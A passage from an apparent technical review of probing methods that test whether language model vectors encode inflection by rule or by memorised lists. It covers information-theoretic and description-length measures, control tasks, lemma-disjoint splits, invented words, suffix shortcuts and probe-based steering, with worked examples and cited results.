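The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. A low loss can therefore come from informative vectors or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the second case as the probe learning the task. But a probe can fit those probabilities well by using either a rule or a memorised list, so this does not separate generalising from memorising.

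Zhu and Rudzicz also compare selectivity, recalculated as a difference in loss, with the gain over a control such as fastText. Each criterion differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate by a similar pair of KL terms, so Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two are nearly equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This is true before the labels are drawn, but once each word has a fixed label and occurs in both the training and test sets, its vector predicts that label, which is why control probes can beat guessing.

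To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and measured the rank correlation between the two criteria, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better, but all of these correlations are weak. The two criteria agreed more closely on practical advice, since both favoured slight weight decay and one small hidden layer.

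### Ease of extraction

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. They care about the work a model does to make a property accessible, which mutual information does not measure. In their example, an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the original is far more useful.

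*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had already acknowledged this possibility, but left it to later work to define ease of extraction. Its first and last authors offered a definition a year later. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure the information available to a learner that has seen only N labelled examples:

I_N(R → T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T | R)

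Both terms are now expected losses. The first is the loss of a learner given only the label frequencies, and the second is the loss of one also given the vectors. The data-processing inequality no longer applies, so a language model can add information by making a label easier to learn. The measured information can also be negative. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors led the learner to overfit, and it did worse than it would have without them.

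Plotting this quantity against N gives a learning curve. If all past forms share part of their vectors, the curve should rise after a few examples, whereas a learner that memorises a list must add each word separately. But memorising a few very common words would also produce an early rise, so the curve alone cannot show that the learner found a rule.

### What a layer adds to the word itself

Hewitt and colleagues limit the probe instead of the data. They choose a family of probes, V, such as all linear ones, and define H_V as the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach. They then ask how much a layer helps a probe that already has the word's input embedding, the vector the model assigns to the word before any context:

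I_V(layer → label | word) = H_V(label | word) − H_V(label | word, layer)

In practice, conditional usable information is measured as the difference in loss between two probes. One receives the word's embedding followed by zeros, and the other receives the embedding followed by the layer's vector.

The older method compares a probe on the layer alone with a probe on the embedding alone, so a layer scores lower if it has lost information about the word. Conditional probing gives the probe the embedding along with the layer, which directly addresses the problem that word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others.

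Conditional probing changes the comparison between the two layers of ELMo. For broad parts of speech, the older method gives the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gives them 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the first layer's lead. In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, the older method shows part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available in the embedding fades, while information from context lasts into much deeper layers.

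For inflection, this measure detects information added by context, not a general rule. Suppose 90% of tokens have forms like *walked*, whose inflection is fixed, and the rest have forms like *walk*, which are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. A probe that has memorised the inflections of every form has an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits per token, because one token in ten has 1 bit of uncertainty. A later layer can therefore add no more than 0.1 bits, even if it represents the past tense with a fully general pattern. The measure removes that pattern along with any memorised list of forms, because a probe can already use either with the embedding of *walked*.

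A probe's gain can also be small because the full input adds little to simpler inputs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from chosen simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best possible from the full input. The difference between the floor and the ceiling is the headroom. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then changed the data so that it revealed less about a hidden variable. The conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in R²), but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model's share of it stayed at about 95%. Without the headroom for comparison, the smaller gain could be mistaken for damage to the representation.

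In the inflection example, a layer that adds 0.08 bits would recover 80% of the headroom. That would be a good result for context, but it would give no evidence about how a probe recognises *walked*.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Description length comes closer to distinguishing a memorised list from a rule because it measures how hard the labels are to learn as well as the errors the trained probe makes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for every token, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

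If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send Bob a label to which the probe gives probability p. That is 0.07 bits if p is 95% and 4.3 bits if p is 5%. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

Online coding does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and the way it will train. With K possible labels, they proceed as follows:

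1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each.
2. Both train identical probes on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
4. They train again on everything sent so far and repeat the process at 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%.

If tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and there are S blocks, the description length is:

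L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns from few examples can encode the labels in later blocks with few bits, while one that needs to see each word first keeps using extra bits for new words, even if it ends up just as accurate.

### A list and a rule in bits

If each of 2,000 word types is randomly assigned one of eight equally likely labels, encoding a word's label takes 3 bits the first time the word appears, or 6,000 bits for the full list. An ideal probe then memorises the label, so later tokens of the same word need no more bits.

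Now suppose the labels follow a rule with one exception in every twenty words. The probe needs 40 words to find the rule, and encoding their labels takes 3 bits each, or 120 bits. After that, it gives the rule's label a probability of 95% and divides the remaining 5% equally among the other seven. The labels of the remaining 1,862 regular words take about 0.07 bits each, or 138 in total, and those of the 98 exceptions take about 7.1 bits each, or 699. The whole vocabulary takes about 960 bits, less than a sixth of what the list takes.

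Both probes eventually learn every word, so their accuracy on familiar words would be identical. Most of the 960 bits encode exceptions, so the measure allows for some memorisation. This partly answers the objection that selectivity penalises a probe for learning words, since a probe can memorise *sang* and still have a short description length if it handles *walked* and *jumped* by rule.

Online coding costs somewhat more because the probe learns only between blocks. With five tokens of each word in random order, the expected costs are roughly as follows:

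| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | List, bits | Rule and exceptions, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 118 | 17 |
| 80 | 80 | 232 | 33 |
| 160 | 160 | 450 | 64 |
| 320 | 305 | 803 | 114 |
| 625 | 625 | 1,448 | 206 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,198 | 313 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,373 | 338 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 938 | 133 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,680 | 1,338 |

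The two columns are the same until the probe learns the rule. After that, the list needs about seven times as many bits per block as the rule. Even the list uses far fewer than the 30,000 bits needed to send all 10,000 labels without a probe, because words recur.

### Real and random labels in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control version, with the same data and a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, which has no context. Description lengths are in kilobits:

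| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Description length, real | Description length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity is negative. Yet the random labels take about 1.7 times as many bits to send as the real ones. The real labels are easier to learn at first, but a probe without context can't get them all right. Unlike accuracy, description length depends on how easily the probe learns the labels as well as on its final performance.

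A second method, the variational code, produced similar results. Here Alice sends the probe itself, at a cost that depends on how precisely she has to specify its weights, and then the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

In this formula, α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is an average over weights drawn from β. Training also removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 of them when trained on real labels, but 272 and 260 when trained on random ones. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk their probes by hand, whereas this method finds a suitable size during training.

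Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs, the real labels always had a shorter code than the random labels at layer 0, while accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by description length.

Description length still has a problem in common with selectivity if researchers subtract the control. Between layers 1 and 2, the gap between random and real labels grows from 419 to 602 kilobits, although the real labels take more bits to encode at layer 2. The gap grows only because the description length of the random labels increases by more. The description length of the real labels alone favours layer 1.

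### Short codes without a rule

A short description length does not by itself show that a probe found a rule, because a short list also takes few bits to encode. If the 10,000 tokens came from only 20 word types, their random labels would take as little as 60 bits to learn. Uneven labels have a similar effect. If 97% of the 2,000 words had the same label and the other 3% had random ones, an ideal code for this list would take about 560 bits, less than the rule in the example above.

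A control task with the same words and label frequencies guards against both problems. If real labels take far fewer bits to encode than random ones in this comparison, the probe must be using something that words with the same label have in common. This is better evidence for a shared pattern than a difference in final accuracy is. The pattern could still be a spelling or the last piece of a split word.

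Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, also show that description length can rank two representations differently as the dataset grows. One example compares a noisy copy of the label, which is useful immediately but never perfect, with raw data from which a learner can eventually work out every label. For inflection, a vector containing only a word's ending might behave like the noisy label, and a vector identifying the whole word might behave like the raw data. A probe can quickly learn from the ending that *walked* is a past form, but it needs the whole-word vector to learn that *sang* is one.

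Whitney and colleagues suggest subtracting the loss that no probe could avoid and adding up only the surplus:

surplus description length = Σᵢ₌₁^∞ [L(i) − H(Y | X)]

L(i) is the expected loss after i examples, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the input X is known. Since that uncertainty is hard to calculate, a researcher can substitute a loss that counts as good enough, or just report how many examples the probe needs to reach that loss. Either figure measures how hard it is to learn the labels to a chosen standard, and a probe can still meet that standard easily by memorising a short list.

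A newer variant does distinguish a list from a rule, on one condition. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study fine-tuning, in which researchers train the language model further, but the formula can also apply to probes:

excess description length = L − n × final test loss

L is the online description length of n training labels, and the second term is the description length of n new labels after training. In toy models, Donoway and colleagues found that random labels give a value near zero, because the learner learns nothing that helps with new examples.

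This result does not hold for a control task if test words also occur in training. In the 2,000-word example, both probes eventually label familiar words perfectly, so the second term is zero and the list has the larger excess, 8,680 bits to the rule's 1,338. If every training and test word is different, the list takes 6,000 bits to send and new words take just as many, which leaves zero. The rule takes about 960 bits and new words about 850, which leaves roughly 100, so the rule now has the larger excess.

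### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and effort in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead plot accuracy against the probe's complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how well a representation does across the range of probe complexity.

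For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values σᵢ of the weight matrix W. They train each probe to minimise this quantity:

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*, where ‖W‖* = Σᵢ σᵢ(W)

Here hᵢ is a token's vector and tᵢ is its label. Raising λ makes the probe simpler but usually less accurate, so training probes with many values of λ traces out the frontier.

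They tested several representations on parts of speech, including a one-hot encoding, which gives each word type its own position and so encodes only word identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes.

One-hot vectors for different words have nothing in common, so a probe can use them only by memorising each word separately. The measure therefore gives its best scores here to pure memorisation. This may be partly because Pimentel and colleagues updated the one-hot vectors during training but kept the other vectors fixed. The nuclear norm is computed on W, so it appears not to count what the probe stores in the one-hot vectors.

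"Pareto Probing" concludes instead that the task is too easy. Labelling each word from its labels in training, without a neural network, was 86% accurate in English and 83% in Turkish. When the task was changed to finding the full grammatical structure of a sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. Inflection is closer to the easy task, because a word's form usually determines its label.

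One measure of a multi-layer probe's complexity is its accuracy on the *training* set after the labels are shuffled token by token. This shows how many arbitrary examples the probe can store, whether or not they repeat the same word. If a probe can store few such examples but still does well on the real labels of thousands of word types, it probably relies on something those words share. With a small vocabulary, it could instead have memorised each word's label.

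The choice of complexity measure also affects description length. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the nuclear norm corresponds to a particular choice of α, the distribution that Alice and Bob agree on in advance. They add that a researcher could choose α to make almost any kind of probe look simple. Online coding avoids this choice, but its result still depends on the probe's design and training.

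### Description length for inflection and lemmas

Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, applied a description-length measure, online coding, to models of inflection, but they probed for features of sounds rather than inflections. They trained small transformers in seven languages to produce inflected forms, such as *hugged* from *hug* and the instruction "past". They then tested whether the models' vectors for individual sounds encoded features such as voicing, which separates *b* from *p*.

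Astrach and Pinter report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the description length. A score of 1 means that the probe saved nothing. Shuffled labels scored below 1, while many real features scored higher. This is evidence that the vectors contain regularities, but it rules out a memorised list of sounds and their labels only if each sound kept a single label after the shuffling. Astrach and Pinter also trained models only to copy the lemma, and the sound vectors of these models scored as well or better, so the models did not need to learn inflection to encode the features.

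The English data that Li and Subramani used illustrate what description length could add. If the eight inflection labels are equally likely and each form has only one, listing the labels of all 11,720 forms takes about 35,000 bits. With a rule that could be learned from 40 words and had one exception in twenty, encoding the labels would take about 5,100 bits, 85% fewer.

With 7,848 lemmas, each label takes 12.9 bits, so listing the label of every form takes about 152,000 bits. Even if the vectors grouped each lemma's forms perfectly, the probe would still have to learn each lemma's label once, which takes about 102,000 bits. It could save bits only on the other 3,872 forms, so the saving can be no more than 33%.

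## Does the probe generalise to words it was not trained on?

A probe that has memorised the labels of *walked* and *jumped* has no label for *glimpsed*. The most direct way to check whether a probe has learned a rule is therefore to keep some words out of its training data and test it on those. Holding out sentences is not enough, because new sentences consist mostly of words the probe was trained on.

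### Three ways to divide the data

A random split assigns tokens to the training and test sets regardless of which words they are. A type-disjoint split puts each word form in only one of the two sets. A lemma-disjoint split is stricter and keeps all the forms of a lemma in the same set.

Take a vocabulary of eight forms: *arrive*, *arrived*, *listen*, *listened*, *kitchen*, *kitchens*, *village* and *villages*. Three imaginary probes have to tell the nouns from the verbs. One has memorised a list of forms, one has memorised a list of lemmas and can recognise any form of them, and one uses a part of the vector that all verbs share. With guessing at 50%, they would score as follows:

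| Split | Forms in training | Forms in test | List of forms | List of lemmas | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | all eight | all eight | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Type-disjoint | arrive, listened, kitchens, village | arrived, listen, kitchen, villages | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Lemma-disjoint | arrive, arrived, kitchen, kitchens | listen, listened, village, villages | 50% | 50% | 100% |

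With the type-disjoint split, a probe can't succeed by memorising word forms, but it can still succeed by memorising lemmas, because if it has learned that *arrive* is a verb, it can give *arrived* the same label. Only the lemma-disjoint split rules out both strategies.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probe accuracy depends on having other forms of the test words in the training set. The probes were trained to recognise broad categories of meaning, such as words for animals, from a model's readout, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. The readout has one row per vocabulary item, so an ordinary split never puts the same item in both the training and test sets. But 37% of the test items that belonged to a category had another form of the same lemma in the training set. Keeping all forms of a lemma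 on the same side of the split lowered median accuracy slightly, from 87.4% to 84.1%.

Memorising a list of lemmas helps an inflection probe much less, because forms of the same lemma usually have different inflections. A probe that gave *arrived* the label it had learned for *arrive* would be wrong. A type-disjoint split can make an inflection probe look worse than it is if the resemblance between the two forms biases the probe towards labelling *arrived* as "base form".

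Grammatical gender is different because a noun normally keeps its gender in all its forms. This affects the largest set of inflection probes, presented in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* by Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023). It has 247 tasks in 42 languages, covering case, gender, number and tense. Each task has 2,000 training examples, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and no target word occurs in more than one set. A probe therefore can't rely on memorised word forms, but the paper doesn't describe separating lemmas in the same way. A probe that had learned that German *Tisch* ("table") is masculine could do well on *Tische* ("tables") by recognising the noun.

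Stricter splits also discard data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) trains probes on pairs of related words, such as *body* and *leg*, and splits them by lemma. If that pair is in the training set, no pair with *body*, *bodies*, *leg* or *legs* can be in the test set. The split therefore leaves out any pair that has one word from the training lemmas and one from the test lemmas. To still test the probe on all the lemmas, the study uses cross-validation, which repeats the split with a different group of lemmas held out each time.

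### Why selectivity adds little

With a type-disjoint split, no test word appears in the training set, so control accuracy falls to the level of guessing, as the ceiling formula predicts. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus a constant. If guessing gets 36% of the control labels right, probes with real-task accuracies of 90% and 80% have selectivities of 54 and 44 points, which differ by the same ten points as the accuracies.

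In an appendix to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, an April 2026 study of letter counts, Datta and colleagues explain why they left out control tasks. They divided their words 70–15–15 into training, validation and test sets with no word in common, and argue that a probe therefore had nothing to memorise that could help it in the test. They give three supporting reasons: a word that the tokenizer splits is a new combination of pieces, the number of letters in a word cannot be worked out from a token's arbitrary ID, and a linear probe without a bias term has little capacity to memorise.

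The main argument is sound for lists of whole words, but Datta and colleagues go too far in calling memorisation "structurally impossible". Their split, as they describe it, would allow *apple* in the training set and *apples* in the test set, and both contain two *p*'s. Different words can also end in the same piece, and because the probe reads the vector at the last piece, it could memorise how many times a letter tends to occur in words with that ending. In a separate experiment on single tokens, they kept the training and test pieces separate, and accuracy was above 90% in the early layers, so the probes can evidently find letter counts without either shortcut.

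A control task that gives each final piece a random label would still be useful, because pieces can recur even when every test word is new.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words compared

A researcher can also measure memorisation on the real labels, by comparing a probe's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar words. In an ordinary test set, however, the unfamiliar words are mostly rare and the familiar ones mostly common, so a difference in accuracy may not be due to memorisation. Shapiro and colleagues' comparison for multilingual BERT has this weakness.

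In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa, Musil and Mareček remove the bias by choosing both groups in the same way:

1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on the first half only.
3. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in the first half but not the second, and "unseen" if it occurs in the second half but not the first.
4. Compare the probe's accuracy on the seen and unseen words in a separate test set.

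Words are assigned to the two groups at random, so the words in each group should be equally common and difficult. If the probe relies only on a general pattern, it should do equally well on both groups.

They tried this on a model that translates Czech into English, with probes for parts of speech. The probes received either the model's word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, or the output of its encoder, which reflects context. Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy was as follows (in percent):

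| Vectors | Probe | 50 sentences: seen | 50 sentences: unseen | 30,000 sentences: seen | 30,000 sentences: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Linear | 90.5 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Encoder output | Multi-layer | 97.7 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 |
| Word embeddings | Linear | 98.5 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Word embeddings | Multi-layer | 98.5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 94.2 |

The largest gap with context is under five points, so the probes had mostly found a general pattern, but the gap exceeds 20 points with word embeddings and only 50 training sentences.

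Two of these results do not fit well with the advice that researchers have drawn from selectivity. Hewitt and Liang made their probes more selective by cutting the training data, but here the gap shrinks as the training data grow. More data can only help a control probe memorise more words, because random labels have no pattern to find, but on the real task more data also help the probe find the pattern. The comparison between training sizes is a little rough, because a word that appears in only one half of 50 sentences may be quite common, while one that appears in only one half of 30,000 must be rare.

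With word embeddings and 30,000 sentences, the multi-layer probe is 6.2 points better than the linear one on unseen words. Multi-layer probes are usually better at learning random labels, so a researcher who chose by selectivity might well have rejected the probe that generalised better.

The method rarely puts common words in the unseen group. A word that occurs in n training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ of landing there, which is 50% for a word in one sentence but about 0.1% for a word in ten. Rosa and colleagues accept this for the most common words, which they think it makes sense for a network to memorise anyway, but consider it a shortcoming for ordinary nouns and verbs. Bisazza and Tump's method divides the vocabulary, so it can hold out such words. The held-out words still appear in the training sentences as neighbours of other words, so some information about them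 may reach the probe through the neighbours' vectors.

### A fair test for lemmas

Since a lemma probe has no label for a lemma missing from its training data, the fair test is a new form of a known lemma:

1. Choose lemmas with at least three forms in the data.
2. Train the probe on two forms of each, such as *walk* and *walks* with the label "walk", and *jump* and *jumps* with the label "jump".
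3. Test it on the third form, and count how often it assigns *walked* to "walk" and *jumped* to "jump".

Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a lemma part ℓ and an inflection part p, that all these parts are at right angles to one another, and that a simple linear probe adds up the training vectors for each label. If the probe is trained on *walk* and *walks*, its weights for "walk" are 2ℓ(walk) + p(base) + p(third person). The vector of *walked*, which was not in the training set, is ℓ(walk) + p(past), so it scores 2|ℓ(walk)|² for "walk" and zero for "jump", and the probe labels it correctly. If the three forms of *walk* had unrelated vectors, *walked* would score zero for every lemma and the probe could do no better than chance.

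The result depends on which forms the researcher holds out. If the probe had trained on *jump* and *jumped* instead, its weights for "jump" would include p(past), and *walked* would score |p(past)|² for "jump". Whenever that score exceeds 2|ℓ(walk)|², the probe picks the wrong lemma, even though the vectors group the forms of *walk* together. Holding out the same inflection for every lemma avoids this error.

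A good score would still need to be compared with the score from spelling alone. A program that chose the lemma with the most letters in common would get *walked* right without a language model. Held-out forms like *went* (for *go*) and *bought* (for *buy*) are more informative, and so are pairs like *planed* and *planned*, which look alike but belong to different lemmas.

Li and Subramani's English data would allow this test, but only on a modest scale. A researcher could hold out at most 3,872 forms and still leave every lemma at least one for training, or fewer if every lemma needs two.

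### Words that are new to the model as well

A held-out word is new to the probe but usually not to the language model, whereas an invented word is new to both. If *glimpsed* is held out, for example, it may still have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, and the model may have stored it as a past form.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used invented words to test probes for sentence structure. They replaced real words in a standard test set with words of the same grammatical category, drawn from 1,361 invented but plausible English word types and inflected by regular rules. This kept the structure of the sentences but removed most of their meaning. The probes had been trained on ordinary sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

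One probe identified the grammatical links between words. The share it got right fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that used word vectors without context. The other probe predicted how far apart two words are in the sentence's structure, and was scored by correlation. Its lead over a simple baseline with BERT fell from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2 it scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

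The probes had therefore relied partly on word meaning when they seemed to detect structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about whether the models encode syntax, because the probes may be at fault. Training the probes on invented words as well would be a fairer test, but the researchers did not have enough of these words.

For inflection, the closest evidence comes from a test without a trained probe. Haley (2020), in *This is a BERT. Now there are several of them*, gave BERT models short sentences with an invented noun as the subject and the verb hidden. After "the biks", for instance, the model had to prefer "laugh" to "laughs". Haley used 24 invented nouns in each of five languages. Guessing would get 50%, and the models scored as follows on simple sentences:

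| Language | Models | Real nouns | Invented nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 100% | 87% |
| French | 3 | 92–99% | 89–99% |
| Spanish | 2 | 89–98% | 81–90% |
| Dutch | 2 | 93–100% | 77–85% |
| German | 3 | 100% | 70–80% |

All the models did much better than chance, so they must have some information about the number of nouns they were not trained on. But the French scores are less impressive than they look, because a French article already shows whether its noun is singular or plural. German is harder because it has several plural endings and its articles are often ambiguous. Most of the German errors were plural nouns that the models treated as singular.

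Some of the losses come from the tokenizer. One Dutch model's tokenizer replaced four of the 24 invented nouns with a symbol for unknown text. Excluding those four raises the model's score from 85% to 93%. A probe tested on invented words would have the same problem, because it cannot detect a plural that the tokenizer has deleted.

These are also small models from 2020 or earlier, and the results say little about what current ones can do.

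### Reading the ending

A probe can correctly label new words, and even invented ones, by using their suffixes. If it has learned that words ending in *-ed* are past forms, it will label *glimpsed* correctly using only the word's spelling from the model. This is a useful rule in English, but because it is about letters, a researcher needs further evidence to show that the model represents the past tense.

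Using the vector at the last piece of a split word makes it easier for a probe to rely on the suffix. If a tokenizer cuts both *jumped* and *glimpsed* before the "ed", their last pieces are identical, and in layers near the input their vectors are too, apart from any information about position. Test words that are absent from the training set can therefore still share pieces with training words. In Acs and colleagues' data, multilingual BERT splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar multilingual model, splits them into 2.6. They chose between the first and last piece by accuracy on the validation set, and the last piece was more accurate in 98% of the tasks.

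Their baselines show how far spelling can go. One was a small network that read the sentence letter by letter and had no training beyond the 2,000 examples for each task. Average accuracy on the held-out words was as follows (in percent):

| Task | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of verbs | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Number of verbs | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| Number of nouns | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 |
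| Case of nouns | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 |
| All 247 tasks | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |

On verb tense, multilingual BERT scores only one point higher than a network that learned everything from letters. A probe's high score on unfamiliar verbs is therefore weak evidence that the model represents tense as such. On noun case, multilingual BERT scores about ten points higher, so there the model contributes much more than spelling.

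Probes on untrained models, whose weights were all random, still reached 67.0% accuracy with multilingual BERT and 70.1% with XLM-RoBERTa, when always choosing the most common label would get 41.0%. Acs and colleagues conclude that probes on random models rely on word identity. But no target word occurs in both the training and test sets, so memorising whole words cannot explain the result. Context seems to contribute little, since hiding neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed accuracy by less than a point. The probes most likely memorised pieces of words, mainly endings, that recur in different words. If so, memorised pieces alone can close more than half of the gap between choosing the most common label and the trained model's score, in a test designed to prevent memorisation.

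Testing only words that the tokenizer leaves whole would remove the shared pieces, but a probe might still use the shortcut by detecting from the vector of an unsplit *jumped* that the word ends in *-ed*. The letter-counting probes in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* worked on single tokens that they had not trained on, so a token's vector evidently carries information about its spelling.

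Rosa and colleagues' translation model is an exception. It treated each Czech word as a single unit and had no access to letters, yet the multi-layer probe reached 94.2% when predicting the parts of speech of unseen words from their embeddings alone. The embeddings must have grouped words by how Czech speakers use them. A similar experiment on inflection would be useful.

### Irregular forms, unmarked forms and decoys

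With ordinary language models, the way to detect suffix reading is to choose test words for which the ending gives the wrong answer or none at all:

| Test word | Correct label | Likely answer from the ending |
|---|---|---|
| *glimpsed* | past | past |
| *ran* | past | base form |
| *cut*, in "yesterday they cut it" | past | base form |
| *sheep*, in "two sheep" | plural | singular |
| *bed* | singular | past |
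| *lens* | singular | plural |

The irregular forms used to test the probe must all be absent from its training data, or it could memorise them. They also need separate scores, because they may be such a small share of the word types in a test set that a probe could fail on all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

*Bed* and *lens* are decoys that test for the mistake Hewitt and Liang's flexible probes made when they took "Dataproducts" for a plural. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) uses decoys on speech. It takes the difference between the vectors for *daughter* and *daughters* and tests whether adding it to *beside* leads to *besides*, which is not a plural. In a probe of the speech model Wav2Vec, such false inflections worked about as well as real ones. Differences taken from plural nouns also worked fairly well on third-person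 verbs, which add the same sounds. The study concludes that grammar has a very limited role in what the probe computes. If the researchers had tested only real plurals, the result would have looked like a general representation of number.

The forms *cut* and *sheep* do not show their inflection, so the probe can succeed on them only if the vector contains information from the sentence. Models like Pythia and Llama process text from left to right. In "they cut it yesterday", the vector at *cut* therefore cannot reflect *yesterday*, and a wrong answer would not count against the probe or the model. Li and Subramani say that they did not specifically examine forms with more than one grammatical function. Acs and colleagues kept such forms in their data, including the English verb *read*, whereas some earlier studies had filtered them out.

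A probe can also use context as a shortcut. When Acs and colleagues hid the target word, the probes still averaged 75.8% with multilingual BERT and 80.0% with XLM-RoBERTa. A probe that labels *ran* correctly in "yesterday they ran home" may have used "yesterday". To test whether the information comes from the word itself, a researcher can compare "they ran" with "they run", where everything before the verb is the same.

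If the probe passes that comparison without having trained on *ran*, the vectors of *ran* and *walked* must share something other than an ending. This would be good evidence that the model has a general representation of the past tense, but not that it forms the past tense by rule. The probe could also generalise to a word like *went*, which the model must have memorised as a past form because nothing in the spelling of *go* leads to it.

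## Does the model itself apply a rule when it inflects?

Even if the vectors of all past forms share a part that a probe can read, the model may not use that part. It could be a by-product of the *-ed* spelling. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change it and check whether the model's own output changes. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it.

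To show that a model has a rule, we need evidence from words it cannot have memorised, as well as evidence that it uses the information in its word vectors. Use alone is not enough, because the model might have memorised that *keys* is plural, marked the word's vector as plural, and then used that mark to choose "are" over "is".

### Steering an inflection

Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection inside the models. For each pair of inflections, they averaged the vectors of the words in each category and subtracted one average from the other. For example, subtracting the *-ed* average from the *-ing* average and adding the result to the vector of *jumped* should make it resemble *jumping*. They multiplied the difference by a strength λ before adding it, and a moderate λ of 5 was enough to flip the inflection at a high rate in most models.

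However, a flip here means that their own linear probe changed its answer. They did not measure whether the model went on to treat *jumped* as *jumping*, and the probe's answer was almost bound to change. Let w be the probe's weights for *-ing* minus its weights for *-ed*, so that the probe favours *-ing* when w·x is positive. If m(ing) and m(ed) are the two average vectors, steering changes the score to:

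w·(x + λ[m(ing) − m(ed)]) = w·x + λ[w·m(ing) − w·m(ed)]

The last bracket is the average score of *-ing* words minus the average score of *-ed* words. It is positive for any probe that distinguishes the two, so steering always moves the score the intended way, and a large enough λ always makes the probe favour *-ing* over *-ed*. This would happen even if the steering direction had no effect on the rest of the model.

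The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A better test would be to add the vector, run the remaining layers, and check which words the model predicts. If steering "the key" towards the plural made the model continue with "are", that would show that the steered direction affects the model's predictions as well as the probe's.

### Removing number from BERT

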